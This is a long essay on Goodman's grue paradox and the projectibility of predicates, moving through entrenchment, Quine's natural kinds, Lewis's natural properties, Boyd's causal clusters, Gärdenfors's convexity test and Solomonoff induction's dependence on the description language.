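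The reason is good only for a learner who already sorts marbles by colour. Joseph Ullian, who defended Goodman's theory with him, coined "schmolor" for the grue speaker's counterpart to colour. Two things have the same schmolor if both are grue or both are bleen.

If people empty several bags of green and blue marbles before *t*, any of those bags that is uniform in colour is also uniform in schmolor. A bag of ten green marbles has a probability of 1/2 whether the overhypothesis is that each bag has one colour or that each bag has one schmolor. It favours both overhypotheses by 512 to 1 over the hypothesis that a coin toss settles each marble's colour, but a thousand more such bags would leave the odds between the two overhypotheses unchanged. Suppose someone then draws a green marble from a new bag just before *t* and the rest afterwards. The rest will be green if bags are uniform in colour,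 but blue if they are uniform in schmolor.

If the model of Kemp and colleagues had both colour and schmolor among its features, it would find a small α for each. It would then predict with equal confidence that the later marbles will be green and that they will be blue. It avoids this because the researchers chose ordinary features such as colour and shape, and assumed that the model could recognise a new shape as a shape. They acknowledge that overhypotheses do not come "out of thin air" and that any account of induction must start with some knowledge. Adding another level to learn which features to use would not help, because all of its evidence would also come from before *t*.

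Goodman could apply his rule again, since people have long made predictions about uniformity in colour and none about uniformity in schmolor. A learner can use the model to find out whether to project shape or texture, because the two have varied differently in the past. The choice between colour and schmolor still has to rest on something else, which in Goodman's theory is entrenchment.

### Is entrenchment just luck?

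If entrenchment determines which predicates we are justified in projecting, people who had projected different predicates in the past would be right to make different predictions. Olson, in *Similarity, Properties and Concepts*, imagines someone from a culture like ours except that it has a long, rich practice of projecting "grue" instead of "green". Olson argues that, on Goodman's theory, we would have no winning argument that our projections are warranted and his are not. Pointing to our successes would not help, because before *t* every successful prediction about green emeralds matches a successful prediction about grue ones.

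Goodman described the entrenched predicates as the products of "chance choices sanctified by habit", and wrote in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* that they "have thereby become the right ones". Goodman (1984) later held that a category's rightness derives from its entrenchment and does not underlie it. For his purpose, it did not matter why some categories became entrenched and others did not.

He dismissed attempts to explain our choice of the right predicates by psychology rather than luck. He argued that anyone who claims human minds have a built-in tendency to project the right predicates must name some feature that those predicates share and the others lack. Naming that feature would already solve the problem, without any appeal to the mind. He also rejected Quine's suggestion that natural selection disposed people to use the right classes, arguing that "green" and "grue" would have served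 our ancestors equally well.

The position is consistent, but it has a drawback. Most people think the traveller from the grue culture will be wrong about the next emerald, not merely that he is breaking their rules. But Goodman's rule lets each side use its own culture's record to predict that the other will be wrong.

### Describing a habit and justifying it

The most common objection is that Goodman describes what people do without explaining why they should do it. Dorst distinguishes identifying the acceptable inductions from explaining what makes them acceptable. Most philosophers want the explanation, but Goodman, because of his view of justification, thought that nothing was left to explain once the acceptable inductions had been identified.

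Dorst points out that this makes Goodman's treatment of his rivals puzzling. If the aim is only to describe our practice, the rule "project the predicates whose definitions do not mention a time" might be enough. A grue speaker following the same rule would project different predicates, but we don't speak his language, so his results are irrelevant to a description of our practice.

Dorst finds the missing argument in Goodman's 1960 reply to Barker and Achinstein, who had claimed that one painted patch can represent all green things but not all grue things. Goodman answered that a patch of black and white cross-hatching could represent everything grue. Anyone who rules this out as an unusual way of painting is relying on what people are used to, which brings back entrenchment in what Goodman called a "more roundabout and covert way". Dorst extends the argument to Jackson's condition about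 what colour an examined emerald would have been if nobody had examined it. On the standard theory, the answer depends on which imagined situation is most similar to the actual one, and a grue speaker judges similarity differently.

The cross-hatching shows that every rival criterion depends on people using its words in the customary way. But so does any criterion, even, as Dorst notes, a bare list of the projectible predicates. A recipe likewise works only if the cook understands "flour" in the customary way, but that custom doesn't make the bread rise. Goodman needed to show that custom is what separates projectible predicates from the rest under the rival criteria, and the cross-hatching doesn't show that.

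Philosophers have also questioned whether the rule is an accurate description. Kahane (1965), in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, offered counterexamples to the whole theory and to particular parts of it. Andrzej Zabludowski began another series of attacks in 1974, which Goodman and Ullian answered. Creath (1978), in *A Query on Entrenchment*, called the defence by Goodman and his associates ingenious, but thought that one obstacle to applying the theory had not been widely discussed.

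### Does the rule hold back new science?

Science regularly introduces new categories, and a rule that favours old predicates seems to count against them. Goodman replies that entrenchment matters only in choosing between conflicting hypotheses that both fit the evidence so far. A new predicate is not disadvantaged by being new if it has no well-entrenched competitor, and an old hypothesis is rejected if observations violate it, however entrenched its predicates are. A new predicate can also inherit entrenchment from related predicates, which covers cases like the new compound. Goodman (1984) summed up entrenchment as the result of "inertia modified by invention".

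When an old and a new hypothesis fit all the data but disagree about future cases, Goodman's rule favours the old one. In 1800, no instrument could distinguish the simple addition of speeds from the formula that Einstein later gave, which differs noticeably only at speeds close to that of light. If someone had proposed Einstein's formula then, with no other argument for it, the rule would have favoured simple addition. Physicists at the time would have done the same, and it is hard to call them unreasonable. The rule is conservative in much the way that scientists are. It would be too conservative if it also overrode a new hypothesis backed by a good theoretical argument, since it compares only records of use and takes no account of such arguments.

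### What have people been projecting?

Dorst's main objection is that Goodman cannot say what the record of past projections is. Entrenchment belongs to the class that a word picks out, so Goodman needs to know which class people have picked out with "green". Everything they called green before *t* was also grue. Their past predictions therefore fit the claim that they have been projecting the class of grue things, just as the emeralds observed before *t* fit the claim that all emeralds are grue.

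Goodman's own arguments count against the obvious ways of settling whether a speaker means green or grue by "green". Pointing at samples doesn't help, because each sample is both green and grue. Nor does it help if the speaker says she would never call a blue emerald "green", even after *t*, because someone who used "green" for grue things and "blue" for bleen things would say the same. Goodman also rejected the appeal to a shared human tendency to carry on from examples in the same way when others used it to explain projectibility.

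Goodman might appeal to each person's own record, since surely I know what I have meant by "green". Dorst replies that the same difficulty arises for one person's record. If nothing distinguishes the two predicates except their records of use, nothing makes it true that I was using one and not the other. This is close to a puzzle about meaning that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. The puzzle is what makes it true that someone who says "plus" means addition and not a function that differs from it only for sums the person has never done. Dorst concludes that Goodman's riddle, as Goodman understood it, is a special case of that puzzle.

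Goodman credits the record of past use to the class a predicate picks out rather than to the word, so a change of vocabulary doesn't change which predictions are valid. But this choice also causes the trouble, because we can check a word's record in past texts but can't settle from them which class that record belongs to.

Dorst applies a similar construction to Goodman's rule itself. A hypothesis is "protoprojectible" if it is projectible and the time is before *t*, or if it is unprojectible and the time is later. So far, the hypotheses that the rule selects have been both projectible and protoprojectible. If we expect the rule to keep selecting the right hypotheses because "projectible" is better entrenched than "protoprojectible", we are using the rule to support itself.

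Goodman's general answer to demands of this kind was that a philosopher has to take some things as clear in order to explain others, and that if we "sourly refuse to take anything, even tentatively, as clear", no explanation is possible. He could therefore say that what people mean by "green" is clear enough to start from. That is a fair reply to someone who doubts everything, and the riddle can't be stated unless "green" and "grue" differ in meaning. Dorst objects that Goodman treats human classifications as clear and nature's as obscure when the same argument counts against both. Someone who thinks that green things really resemble one another in a way that grue things do not can use that resemblance to explain both what people mean by "green" and why they project it. Goodman denied that there was any such difference.

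## Does nature favour some predicates over others?

The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine thought that green things really are more alike than grue things. In his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969), he proposed that a predicate is projectible if the things it is true of form a kind. A *natural kind* is a grouping that reflects the structure of the world and not just human interests (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Natural Kinds*, 2008). "Green" would pick out a kind, but "grue" would not. Neither would "non-black" or "non-raven", so Quine could deny that a yellow cow confirms that all ravens are black. He still had to explain what makes a group of things a kind.

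### An innate sense of similarity

Quine explained kinds by similarity, and he thought that people and animals are born with a sense of it. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Quine argued that some such sense has to come before learning, and the encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes him: "Without some such prior spacing of qualities, we could never acquire a habit". If everything were equally like the red circle, the animal could not learn from the reward what else to respond to.

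Quine then asked why predictions that rely on this sense so often come true, and answered with natural selection. Creatures that keep getting their inductions wrong have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind" (quoted in Scholz, 2024, *Conceptual Spaces*).

Science revises our innate sense of similarity. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists class it with the kangaroo. Quine wrote, in a passage reprinted on the web page *Evolution Quotes* (2012), that things are similar in the scientific sense if they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine revealed by science". He thought that a mature science eventually stops needing the notion of similarity. At first, calling a lump of sugar soluble may mean only that it is the same kind of thing as lumps that have dissolved. Once chemists can describe the molecular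 structure that makes things dissolve, they can use that description instead of appealing to kinds.

Quine thought colours matter for finding food but would not count as kinds in physics. On his account, then, "green" is better than "grue" only as a rough early guide.

Quine never found a satisfactory definition of similarity or of kinds, and called the two "substantially one notion". A grue speaker could therefore accept everything he wrote about kinds and add that, to her, two grue emeralds look alike. His argument against her is that evolution would have removed people like her.

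### What natural selection could not have tested

Suppose that the green berries on some bush are poisonous and the blue ones are nourishing. Two foragers each fall ill after eating a green berry. From then on, one avoids green berries and the other avoids grue ones. Every berry that either of them examines before *t* is green if and only if it is grue, so until then they avoid the same berries and have the same chance of leaving descendants. Goodman rejected Quine's appeal to evolution for this reason, since selection has acted only on cases from before *t*.

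Selection can remove some grue-like habits. If the second forager's *t* had been the year 1000, her descendants would have started eating green berries in that year and fallen ill. But infinitely many dates are still to come, and the habits that would change on those dates have done no harm yet.

A better defence of Quine is that an animal needs less equipment to sort things by colour than by grue. To sort berries by colour, it needs only eyes that respond differently to different kinds of light. To sort them by grue, it would also need to keep track of the date or of which berries someone had examined. That would take extra nerve tissue, which uses energy and brings no benefit before *t*. So biology can explain why animals project green.

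This explains the habit and its success so far. It also gives us reason to think that people will still expect green emeralds after *t*, but not that the emeralds will be green. The explanation also relies on biology and optics, which are results of induction. Quine accepted this because he thought that philosophers have no standpoint outside science from which to justify it. His position is reasonable for someone who wants to know how induction works, but it gives a grue speaker no reason to change her mind.

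Scholz discusses another difficulty, which is that selection favours habits that help animals survive, whether or not those habits are accurate. A hiker who mistakes a boulder for a bear comes to little harm, but the opposite mistake can be fatal, so evolution may well have left people too ready to see animals where there are none. A defender of Quine can answer that science corrects such errors, as it did when zoologists stopped grouping dolphins with fish. But then the support for our concepts comes from the success of science, and the appeal to evolution adds little.

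### Counting shared properties

We cannot avoid relying on someone's sense of similarity by measuring similarity as the number of properties two things share. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved this in what he named the theorem of the ugly duckling. If every class of things counts as a property, any two things share exactly as many properties as any other two, so by this measure an ugly duckling is as similar to a duckling as two ducklings are to each other.

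The theorem is easy to check for three stones. Let A be a green emerald that someone examined before *t*, B a green emerald that nobody did, and C a blue sapphire that nobody did. Each stone is either in a class or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes. Each of them fits a description that has already come up:

| Stones in the class | A predicate true of just those stones |
|---|---|
| None | neither green nor blue |
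| A | examined before *t* |
| B | bleen |
| C | blue |
| A and B | green |
| A and C | grue |
| B and C | not examined before *t* |
| A, B and C | stone |

The two emeralds, A and B, share exactly two classes, "green" and "stone". The examined emerald and the sapphire, A and C, also share two, "grue" and "stone", and B and C share "not examined before *t*" and "stone". In general, *n* things form 2ⁿ classes. A class that contains two particular things can include or exclude each of the other *n* − 2, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² classes. For every pair there are also 2ⁿ⁻² classes that exclude both things, so the pairs remain equal if we count those too.

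The emeralds are more alike only if "green" counts for more than "grue". We could give each class a weight and add up the weights, but our choice of weights would then determine the answer. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treated the ugly duckling and Goodman's emerald as cases of one general theorem.

Goodman reached a similar conclusion in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970). He argued that calling two things similar conveys almost nothing until one specifies in what respect, and that the word "similar" is then no longer needed. At an airport, for example, a spectator may group luggage by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination, and none of them is mistaken about which bags are alike.

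Goodman made the same point about prediction. Whatever happens, the future will be like the past in some respects and unlike it in others, so the advice to expect similar things is empty. If all the emeralds first examined after *t* are blue, they will be like the earlier ones in being grue. He suggested that people may instead call things similar partly because they are used to making predictions from one to the other.

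This is a strong objection to deriving projectibility from similarity alone, but it doesn't show that all respects of similarity are equally good. The passenger and the pilot both have good reasons for grouping the bags as they do, and those reasons depend partly on the bags themselves.

### An elite minority of properties

The American philosopher David Lewis agreed that counting shared properties was no use, and concluded that some properties must be special. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) he used "property" for any class of things, actual or merely possible, however miscellaneous, so grue is as much a property as green. "Properties carve reality at the joints", Lewis wrote, "and everywhere else as well." Any two things therefore share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, whether they are exact duplicates or completely unalike.

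He contrasted these with the universals of the Australian philosopher David Armstrong. A universal is a single entity wholly present in each thing that has it, so two things that share one literally have something in common. Armstrong accepted only the universals needed to account for how things objectively resemble one another and what they can cause. Lewis listed "not golden", "owned by Fred" and "grue" among the supposed universals that this rules out.

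Lewis took no side on whether universals exist. He needed a distinction between most properties and a small minority that he called *natural*. Things that share a natural property resemble one another because of it, and natural properties are relevant to what things cause. One could pick them out with universals, or treat the distinction as a basic fact with no further explanation. One could also start from facts about resemblance, but only in a cumbersome form such as "these things resemble one another and do not likewise resemble those".

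Naturalness comes in degrees. The best candidates for *perfectly* natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Being metallic is less natural, because there is probably no single universal that all metals share, only a family of closely related ones. Lewis also thought it unlikely that colours such as red are universals. Green would therefore be only somewhat natural, though more natural than grue.

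### Laws, words and thoughts

Lewis used the distinction to address two problems for Goodman's theory. The first is how to separate laws from accidental generalisations. Lewis thought that laws are the regularities that belong to the best overall description of the world, meaning the one that best combines simplicity with strength, or how much it tells us. But anyone who may invent predicates can make a description as simple as they like. Suppose "F" is true of everything in any possible world where the complete truth about our world holds, and of nothing in any other world. The single axiom "Everything is F" is then as short as an axiom can be, and no description could be stronger, because it implies every truth about our world. Every regularity would follow from it and so count as a law, including the one about the third sons in the room.

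Lewis's remedy was to compare the simplicity of descriptions only when their basic predicates stand for perfectly natural properties. "F" does not, so a description that uses it must spell out its definition in full and is no longer simple.

The other is Dorst's problem of what makes "green" mean green and not grue. Hilary Putnam had raised the same sort of problem for language as a whole. One can reinterpret the words of a theory in wildly different ways and still have all its sentences come out true. Lewis answered that the right interpretation is the one that best combines fit with how people use their words and the naturalness of what it takes the words to stand for. Green and grue fit past use of "green" equally well, but green is more natural, so that is what the word means.

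Lewis treated thoughts in the same way. If a jeweller reaches for a green stone before *t*, we can explain this by saying that she wants a green stone or that she wants a grue one. Lewis thought a correct account of her mind attributes to her the more natural desire, and likewise the expectation that emeralds will be green rather than grue, unless her behaviour gives us a reason not to.

Lewis held that natural properties help to determine what people are thinking about, so he could not let psychology decide which properties are natural without arguing in a circle. Scholz quotes him rejecting "a psychologistic theory of naturalness".

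### Is naturalness discovered or only posited?

Many philosophers find Lewis's appeal to naturalness too convenient. Nobody has observed that green is more natural than grue, and every observation before *t* is what we would expect if grue were the natural one. Goodman preferred to speak of "relevant" kinds. Hacking (2007) explains in *Natural Kinds* that, for Goodman, a kind is relevant to some purpose and not natural in general. On this view, Lewis has named the difference between green and grue but has not explained it.

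Lewis defended the distinction on the grounds that he needed it to account for laws, meaning and what makes two things duplicates. He thought one could reject universals, but "their work must be done" in some other way. Every theory leaves something unexplained, and Goodman himself had said that nobody can explain anything without taking something as clear. Lewis's argument is respectable, but it would persuade only someone who shares his view of laws and meaning.

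Scholz offers a different argument, from the success of science. People have sent rockets to Mars and vaccinated against polio, which he argues would be very surprising if scientific concepts did not capture the structure of the world. Slater and Borghini, in *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery*, raise the idea that agreement between classifications may also be evidence that they are discovered rather than invented. The biologist Ernst Mayr reported that the people he lived with in the mountains of New Guinea had 136 names for the 137 species of bird he distinguished there. However, people might agree only because they have the same kind of eyes and brains. This is partly why some AI researchers look for "natural latents", variables on which quite different learners would have to agree.

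Both arguments make it plausible that the world has some structure that human concepts follow. But all their evidence comes from before *t*, so a rocket engineer who thought in grue-like terms could make the same arguments.

Naturalness also doesn't justify, by itself, the prediction that unexamined emeralds are green. Even if green is more natural than grue, they could be blue, because nothing in Lewis's account requires a natural property shared by all the examined cases to extend to the unexamined ones. To predict that they are green, we have to assume that the world's regularities mostly follow its natural properties. This is Hume's principle of uniformity again, with the respects in which nature is uniform now specified.

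Still, unlike Goodman, Lewis can say that if the next emerald is green, the traveller from the grue culture was mistaken about the stones rather than about local custom, because he failed to see how emeralds resemble one another.

### Clusters held together by causes

Richard Boyd, another American philosopher, argued that induction needs categories that fit the causes at work. In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991) he traced the problem back to John Locke, who held in the seventeenth century that sorting things into kinds is "the workmanship of the understanding". Locke also supposed that a substance's behaviour depends on the arrangement of its tiny parts. Suppose every piece of gold tested so far has dissolved in a certain acid because of such an arrangement. We can expect the next piece to dissolve only if we have reason to think its parts are arranged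 similarly, and we have no such reason if people have drawn the boundaries of "gold" arbitrarily.

Boyd's kinds are often clusters of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. Tigers share stripes, four legs, a taste for meat and many other properties because they inherit them from common ancestors and live in similar conditions. A white tiger with three legs is still a tiger, so no short list of properties defines the kind. Scientists have to find out which properties belong to the cluster, and they can be wrong, as people were when they thought whales were fish.

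The philosopher Ian Hacking had objected that when things belong together only by family resemblance, people, not nature, have grouped them. Boyd replied that this cannot be true of a category that scientists use successfully in induction and explanation, because the causal structure of the world, not human agreement, has to determine which properties go into the cluster. He extended the account to social categories on the same condition.

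Emeralds fit this account well. They are crystals of the mineral beryl, and traces of chromium or vanadium make them green. No known process would make a beryl crystal with the same traces blue if no one had examined it before *t*. This explanation of the colour is a better reason to predict that emeralds will be green after *t* than a bare count of green emeralds is, and chemists can test it by growing crystals with and without chromium.

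A determined grue speaker will say that chromium makes beryl grue, and all the crystals that chemists have grown so far are consistent with her claim. This fits Boyd's view that scientists can judge which predicates to project only by relying on theories they already hold. He took the success of this method as evidence that the theories are approximately true. That argument works against someone who shares most of our science, but not against a grue speaker who has rewritten all of it.

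### Convex regions

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors wanted a test for projectibility that a machine could apply. In *Induction, Conceptual Spaces and AI* (1990), he argued that a computer program that stores its knowledge as sentences faces the same problem as Hempel and Carnap, since logic treats all predicates alike. *Three Levels of Inductive Inference* (1992) illustrated this with a program from an AI textbook that learns which playing cards belong to some class. Its designers supply a list of permitted predicates, such as "red" and "face card", and leave out others, such as "bent" and "played with the left hand". Gärdenfors objected that much of the induction has already taken place once the designers have chosen the list.

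Gärdenfors proposed to represent things as points in a *conceptual space*, whose dimensions are qualities such as temperature, weight, pitch or hue. Similar things lie close together, and a property is a region of the space. He called a region natural only if it is *convex*, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. His rule was that only convex properties may figure in inductive inferences. Mormann (1993), in *Natural predicates and topological structures of conceptual spaces*, gives the mathematical reason for adding such structure. Plain set theory provides no basis for calling one class more natural than another, so some further notion, like "between", is needed to distinguish them.

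Let hue run from 0 to 100, with green from 20 to 40 and blue from 60 to 80, and let the second dimension be the time at which someone first examines the thing. The green region is a straight band from 20 to 40 at all times, so it is convex. The grue region is the same band before *t* but jumps to 60–80 at *t*. A stone of hue 30 first examined a year before *t* and a stone of hue 70 first examined a year after *t* are both grue. The point halfway between them has hue 50, a turquoise that is neither green nor blue, so it lies outside the grue region. The region is therefore not convex, and grue fails the test.

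Now change the first dimension. Let a thing's "grue-hue" equal its hue if someone first examines it before *t*, and 100 minus its hue otherwise. The regions change places:

| Property | Hue before *t* | Hue after *t* | Grue-hue before *t* | Grue-hue after *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 20–40 | 20–40 | 20–40 | 60–80 |
| Grue | 20–40 | 60–80 | 20–40 | 20–40 |

In the new space, grue passes the test because it forms a straight band, while the green band jumps at *t*. Two green stones, one from each side of *t*, can have grue-hues of 30 and 70. The point halfway between them is again turquoise, so green fails the test.

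Täljedal, in *Conceptual Space and Projectibility*, presses this objection with a complete colour circle for grue speakers, on which "grue" lies between "bleen" and "yellet". He points out that Gärdenfors had admitted that "it is not difficult to construct a conceptual space" in which grue is convex. Gärdenfors answered that such a space is illegitimate because its dimensions are not natural. Täljedal concludes that convexity was never the real reason for rejecting grue. He seems to be right, because the convexity test replaces a choice between predicates with a choice between dimensions.

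Gärdenfors held that dimensions have several origins. Some, like colour and pitch, are presumably innate. Children learn others, for example when they begin to distinguish the volume of a liquid from its height in the glass. Scientists introduce still others, as Newton did when he separated mass from weight. Gärdenfors relied on evolution for the innate ones, as Quine had, so the problem of the two foragers applies to his account too.

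Täljedal also argues that the rule excludes good predicates. "Mortal" applies to things that are alive at one time and dead at another, and "fragile" to things that stay whole under a light blow and break under a heavy one. "Mortal" has the same jump as grue when drawn in a space of condition and time, and so does "fragile" in a space of condition and force, yet everyone projects both. One can defend the rule by arranging things by the force it takes to break them, since the fragile ones then fill a single stretch at the low end, which is convex. The defence is fair, but it shows again how much the result depends on the choice of dimensions.

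The proposal does better as psychology. Gärdenfors cites a 1961 experiment by Fairbanks and Grubb on American vowels, in which each sound is represented as a point given by two of its frequencies. The sounds that at least three quarters of listeners recognised as a given vowel formed a convex region. If most everyday concepts are like this, convexity describes which predicates people find natural. A designer could use that to help a machine generalise as people do, but this wouldn't show that people generalise correctly.

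### McCarthy's advice to evade the problem

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that engineers need not solve the problem. In *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), he wrote, "Some philosophical problems must be solved for successful AI; others must be evaded", and he counted natural kinds among those to be evaded.

McCarthy's model was a baby learning to talk. The baby takes a black raven as evidence that ravens are black, and green leaves don't confuse it because it cannot express the thought that all non-black things are non-ravens. McCarthy suggested giving a robot a similarly restricted language for its hypotheses, inside a larger language with the full resources of logic. The robot could then reason about its hypotheses in the larger language without being able to form the troublesome ones. He also thought that Quine had underestimated how much is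 innate. Children learn "apple" more easily than "yellow", which suggested to him that they are born ready to pick out whole objects and perhaps some kinds.

The same device would keep out "grue". A robot that has the word "green" and cannot combine colours with dates will never predict blue emeralds. This may be enough for a machine with a fixed task, and its designer needs to know only that people choose "green", not why that choice is right.

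But McCarthy left open what the restricted language should contain, and he noted that science keeps discovering new projectible predicates, such as "positively charged". To make such discoveries, a robot must add predicates to its language, so it needs some way to tell "positively charged" from "grue". A designer also cannot withhold predicates from a neural network, because the network forms its own features during training, including some that people cannot see.

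## Does simplicity favour "green" over "grue"?

A machine that can form any predicate may still rank its hypotheses, and simplicity is an obvious criterion. "All emeralds are green" looks simpler than "All emeralds are grue", because defining grue takes a date and an "or". Occam's razor is the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Since the 1960s, mathematicians have turned it into an exact theory of prediction, so one can calculate how strongly simplicity favours green and see where the preference comes from.

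### Why the evidence leaves the odds alone

Bayes' rule says how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the evidence on the first hypothesis ÷ its probability on the second).

In the example with the bags of marbles, the odds changed because the two hypotheses assigned different probabilities to the evidence. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" both assign a probability of 1 to what people saw before *t*, so the ratio of these probabilities is 1 and the odds don't change.

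A Bayesian who expects green emeralds after *t* must therefore have favoured green in her *prior* probabilities, the ones she gave the hypotheses before seeing any emeralds. On what Sterkenburg calls the establishment view among Bayesians (*Solomonoff induction*, 2026), priors express assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely. Simplicity seems to offer a way to calculate them instead.

### Weighing hypotheses by their length

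We can write each hypothesis as a computer program, a string of 0s and 1s that makes a computer print the predicted observations. We give a program of *L* bits the weight 2⁻ᴸ, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for every bit. Each extra bit halves the weight. The weights add up to at most 1 if no complete program is the beginning of another.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. *Law without law* (Müller, 2019) gives examples. A million zeros and the first million binary digits of π both have very short programs. A record of a thousand coin tosses is far shorter than either string, but it almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself.

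Ray Solomonoff had already used the same idea for prediction in 1964. *Solomonoff's prior* for a string *x* is the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with *x*:

M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *p*), summed over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*.

The probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(*x* followed by 1) divided by M(*x*). Every program that fits the data so far contributes to the prediction, and the short ones contribute most. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that this agrees with both Occam's razor and the Greek philosopher Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that is consistent with the observations.

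We can apply this to emeralds by listing them in the order people first examine them, with 1 for a green stone and 0 for a blue one. The green rule prints 1s forever, while the grue rule prints 1s up to *t* and 0s from then on.

### Twenty bits or thirty-five

The length of a program depends on the *description language*, the code in which one writes it. Suppose that language A has short commands for "green" and "blue", and language B has equally short ones for "grue" and "bleen". With invented but reasonable lengths, the two compare like this:

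| | Green rule | Grue rule | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 20 bits | 35 bits | 2¹⁵, or 32,768 to 1, for green |
| Language B | 35 bits | 20 bits | 32,768 to 1 for grue |

Fifteen bits are enough to specify *t* as one day out of 32,768 (about ninety years), ignoring the bits needed for the "or". A programmer using language A needs those fifteen bits to define grue, while one using B needs them to define green, because in B green things are "grue before *t* and bleen afterwards".

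Considering only these two rules, someone who uses A gives a blue emerald after *t* a probability of about 0.003 per cent, and someone who uses B gives a green one the same probability. Both have followed Occam's razor correctly, and no emerald examined before *t* will change either probability.

Some people think this trick doesn't work with real computer code. In the discussion below an online essay, *The New Riddle of Induction: Neutral and Relative Perspectives on Color*, one commenter recommends replacing words like "green" with programs, since everyone would see at once that the grue program is contrived. Someone points out in reply that a programmer who perceived things as grue would also write a short program to turn wavelengths into colour words, and would think it neutral. If she was wrong, she would find out only after *t*.

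The commenter is right about every programming language in use. But people who already sort things by colour designed those languages, so a program's length in one of them mostly reflects what such people find simple.

### What the invariance theorem controls

Defenders of Solomonoff's approach usually answer that the choice of language matters only up to a constant. They are referring to the *invariance theorem*. Call a language universal if one can write any possible program in it. For any two universal languages A and B there is a number *c* such that, for every string *x*,

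|K_A(*x*) − K_B(*x*)| ≤ *c*,

where K_A(*x*) is the length of the shortest program for *x* in A, and K_B(*x*) is its length in B.

The proof uses a program in A that translates programs from B. Putting this translator in front of the shortest B program for *x* gives an A program for *x* that is longer only by the length of the translator. A translator in the other direction gives the other half of the inequality, and *c* is the length of the longer translator.

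Since *c* is the same for every string, it hardly matters for large bodies of data. If *c* is 1,000 bits and the shortest program for a data set is ten million bits long in one language, the shortest program in the other language is within 0.01 per cent of that length. Sterkenburg notes that, for any two fixed languages, the two values of a string's complexity per symbol converge as the string grows.

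The green and grue rules, however, are both short, and a constant of only 15 bits permits the whole reversal in the table. One rule gets 15 bits longer and the other 15 bits shorter, which changes the odds between them by a factor of 2³⁰, or more than a billion. The theorem also sets no upper limit on *c*. Sterkenburg points out that if one picks the string first and the languages afterwards, its complexities in the two languages can differ by any amount.

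Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how to build such a language. If *s* is the string produced by a million coin tosses, an ordinary universal computer gives it a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A second computer prints *s* whenever its input begins with 0, and runs the ordinary computer on the rest of the input whenever it begins with 1. This computer can still run every program, though each program needs one extra bit, and it gives *s* a probability of more than 1/2. Replacing *s* with the grue sequence produces a universal computer that gives the grue rule at least half of all the weight before anyone has seen an emerald.

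### What green emeralds can rule out

Evidence does count against most grue-like rules, because most of them have already failed. Take a family of rules, one for each whole number *k*, on which all emeralds before number *k* are green and number *k* is the first blue one. Suppose a reasoner divides the family's weight by giving rule *k* the share

1/(*k*(*k* + 1)).

The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. They add up to 1, because the *k*th equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1) and the intermediate terms cancel.

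Ninety-nine green emeralds rule out every rule with *k* from 1 to 99. The remaining rules together started with 1/100 of the family's weight. If the reasoner began with even odds between the green rule and the whole family, the odds are now 100 to 1 for green. The probability that the 100th emerald will be the first blue one is about 1 in 10,000, because most of the remaining weight is on rules that put the change later.

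Solomonoff's prior behaves similarly, though less smoothly. After *n* green emeralds, it gives the next one a probability of roughly 2^(−K(*n*)) of being blue, where K(*n*) is the complexity of the number *n*. Müller puts this at about 1/*n* for most values of *n*, but some large numbers have very short descriptions. A billion is "ten to the ninth", while most ten-digit numbers have to be spelled out digit by digit. A Solomonoff predictor therefore assigns a higher probability to a change after exactly a billion emeralds than after a patternless ten-digit number of them. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* mentions this as a weakness, since predictions that are very good overall are occasionally poor at times with simple descriptions.

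None of this helps against language B, where the rule "always grue" takes 20 bits and has its change at *t*. Green emeralds examined before *t* refute rules with earlier changes, which weakens a preference spread over many dates. But they are consistent with a change at *t*, so "always grue" keeps its lead of 32,768 to 1 over green until then.

An English speaker may object that singling out *t* is arbitrary, because there are infinitely many versions of grue, one for each date, and only one green. As the online essay notes, a grue speaker can reverse this objection. For her, emeralds could change from grue to bleen at infinitely many dates, and what English speakers call green is just the case where they change at *t*. So even a seemingly fair spread of weight over the possible dates of a change requires a prior decision about what counts as no change.

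### A bounded number of mistakes

A person with the wrong language will not go on making mistakes for ever. Suppose that a reasoner always predicts the colour that has more weight behind it, and that the true rule is among those she considers. Each time she is wrong, the rules behind her prediction held at least half of the surviving weight, and the observation refutes them all. After *m* mistakes, no more than (1/2)ᵐ of the original weight is left. The true rule is still there with its prior weight *w*, since no observation refutes it. So *w* ≤ (1/2)ᵐ, which means that

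*m* ≤ log₂(1/*w*).

For a rule of *L* bits, *w* is 2⁻ᴸ and the limit is *L* mistakes. If all emeralds are green, a user of language A makes at most 20 mistakes and a user of B at most 35, however many emeralds they examine. If the user of B considers only the two rules in the table, she makes one mistake, because the first green emerald after *t* refutes the grue rule.

Sterkenburg proves a more general version for predictors that assign probabilities. The loss on each prediction is −log₂ of the probability assigned to what happened, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit and a confident correct prediction gives a loss near zero. On any sequence, the total loss of a weighted mixture of predictors exceeds that of a member with prior weight *w* by at most log₂(1/*w*) bits.

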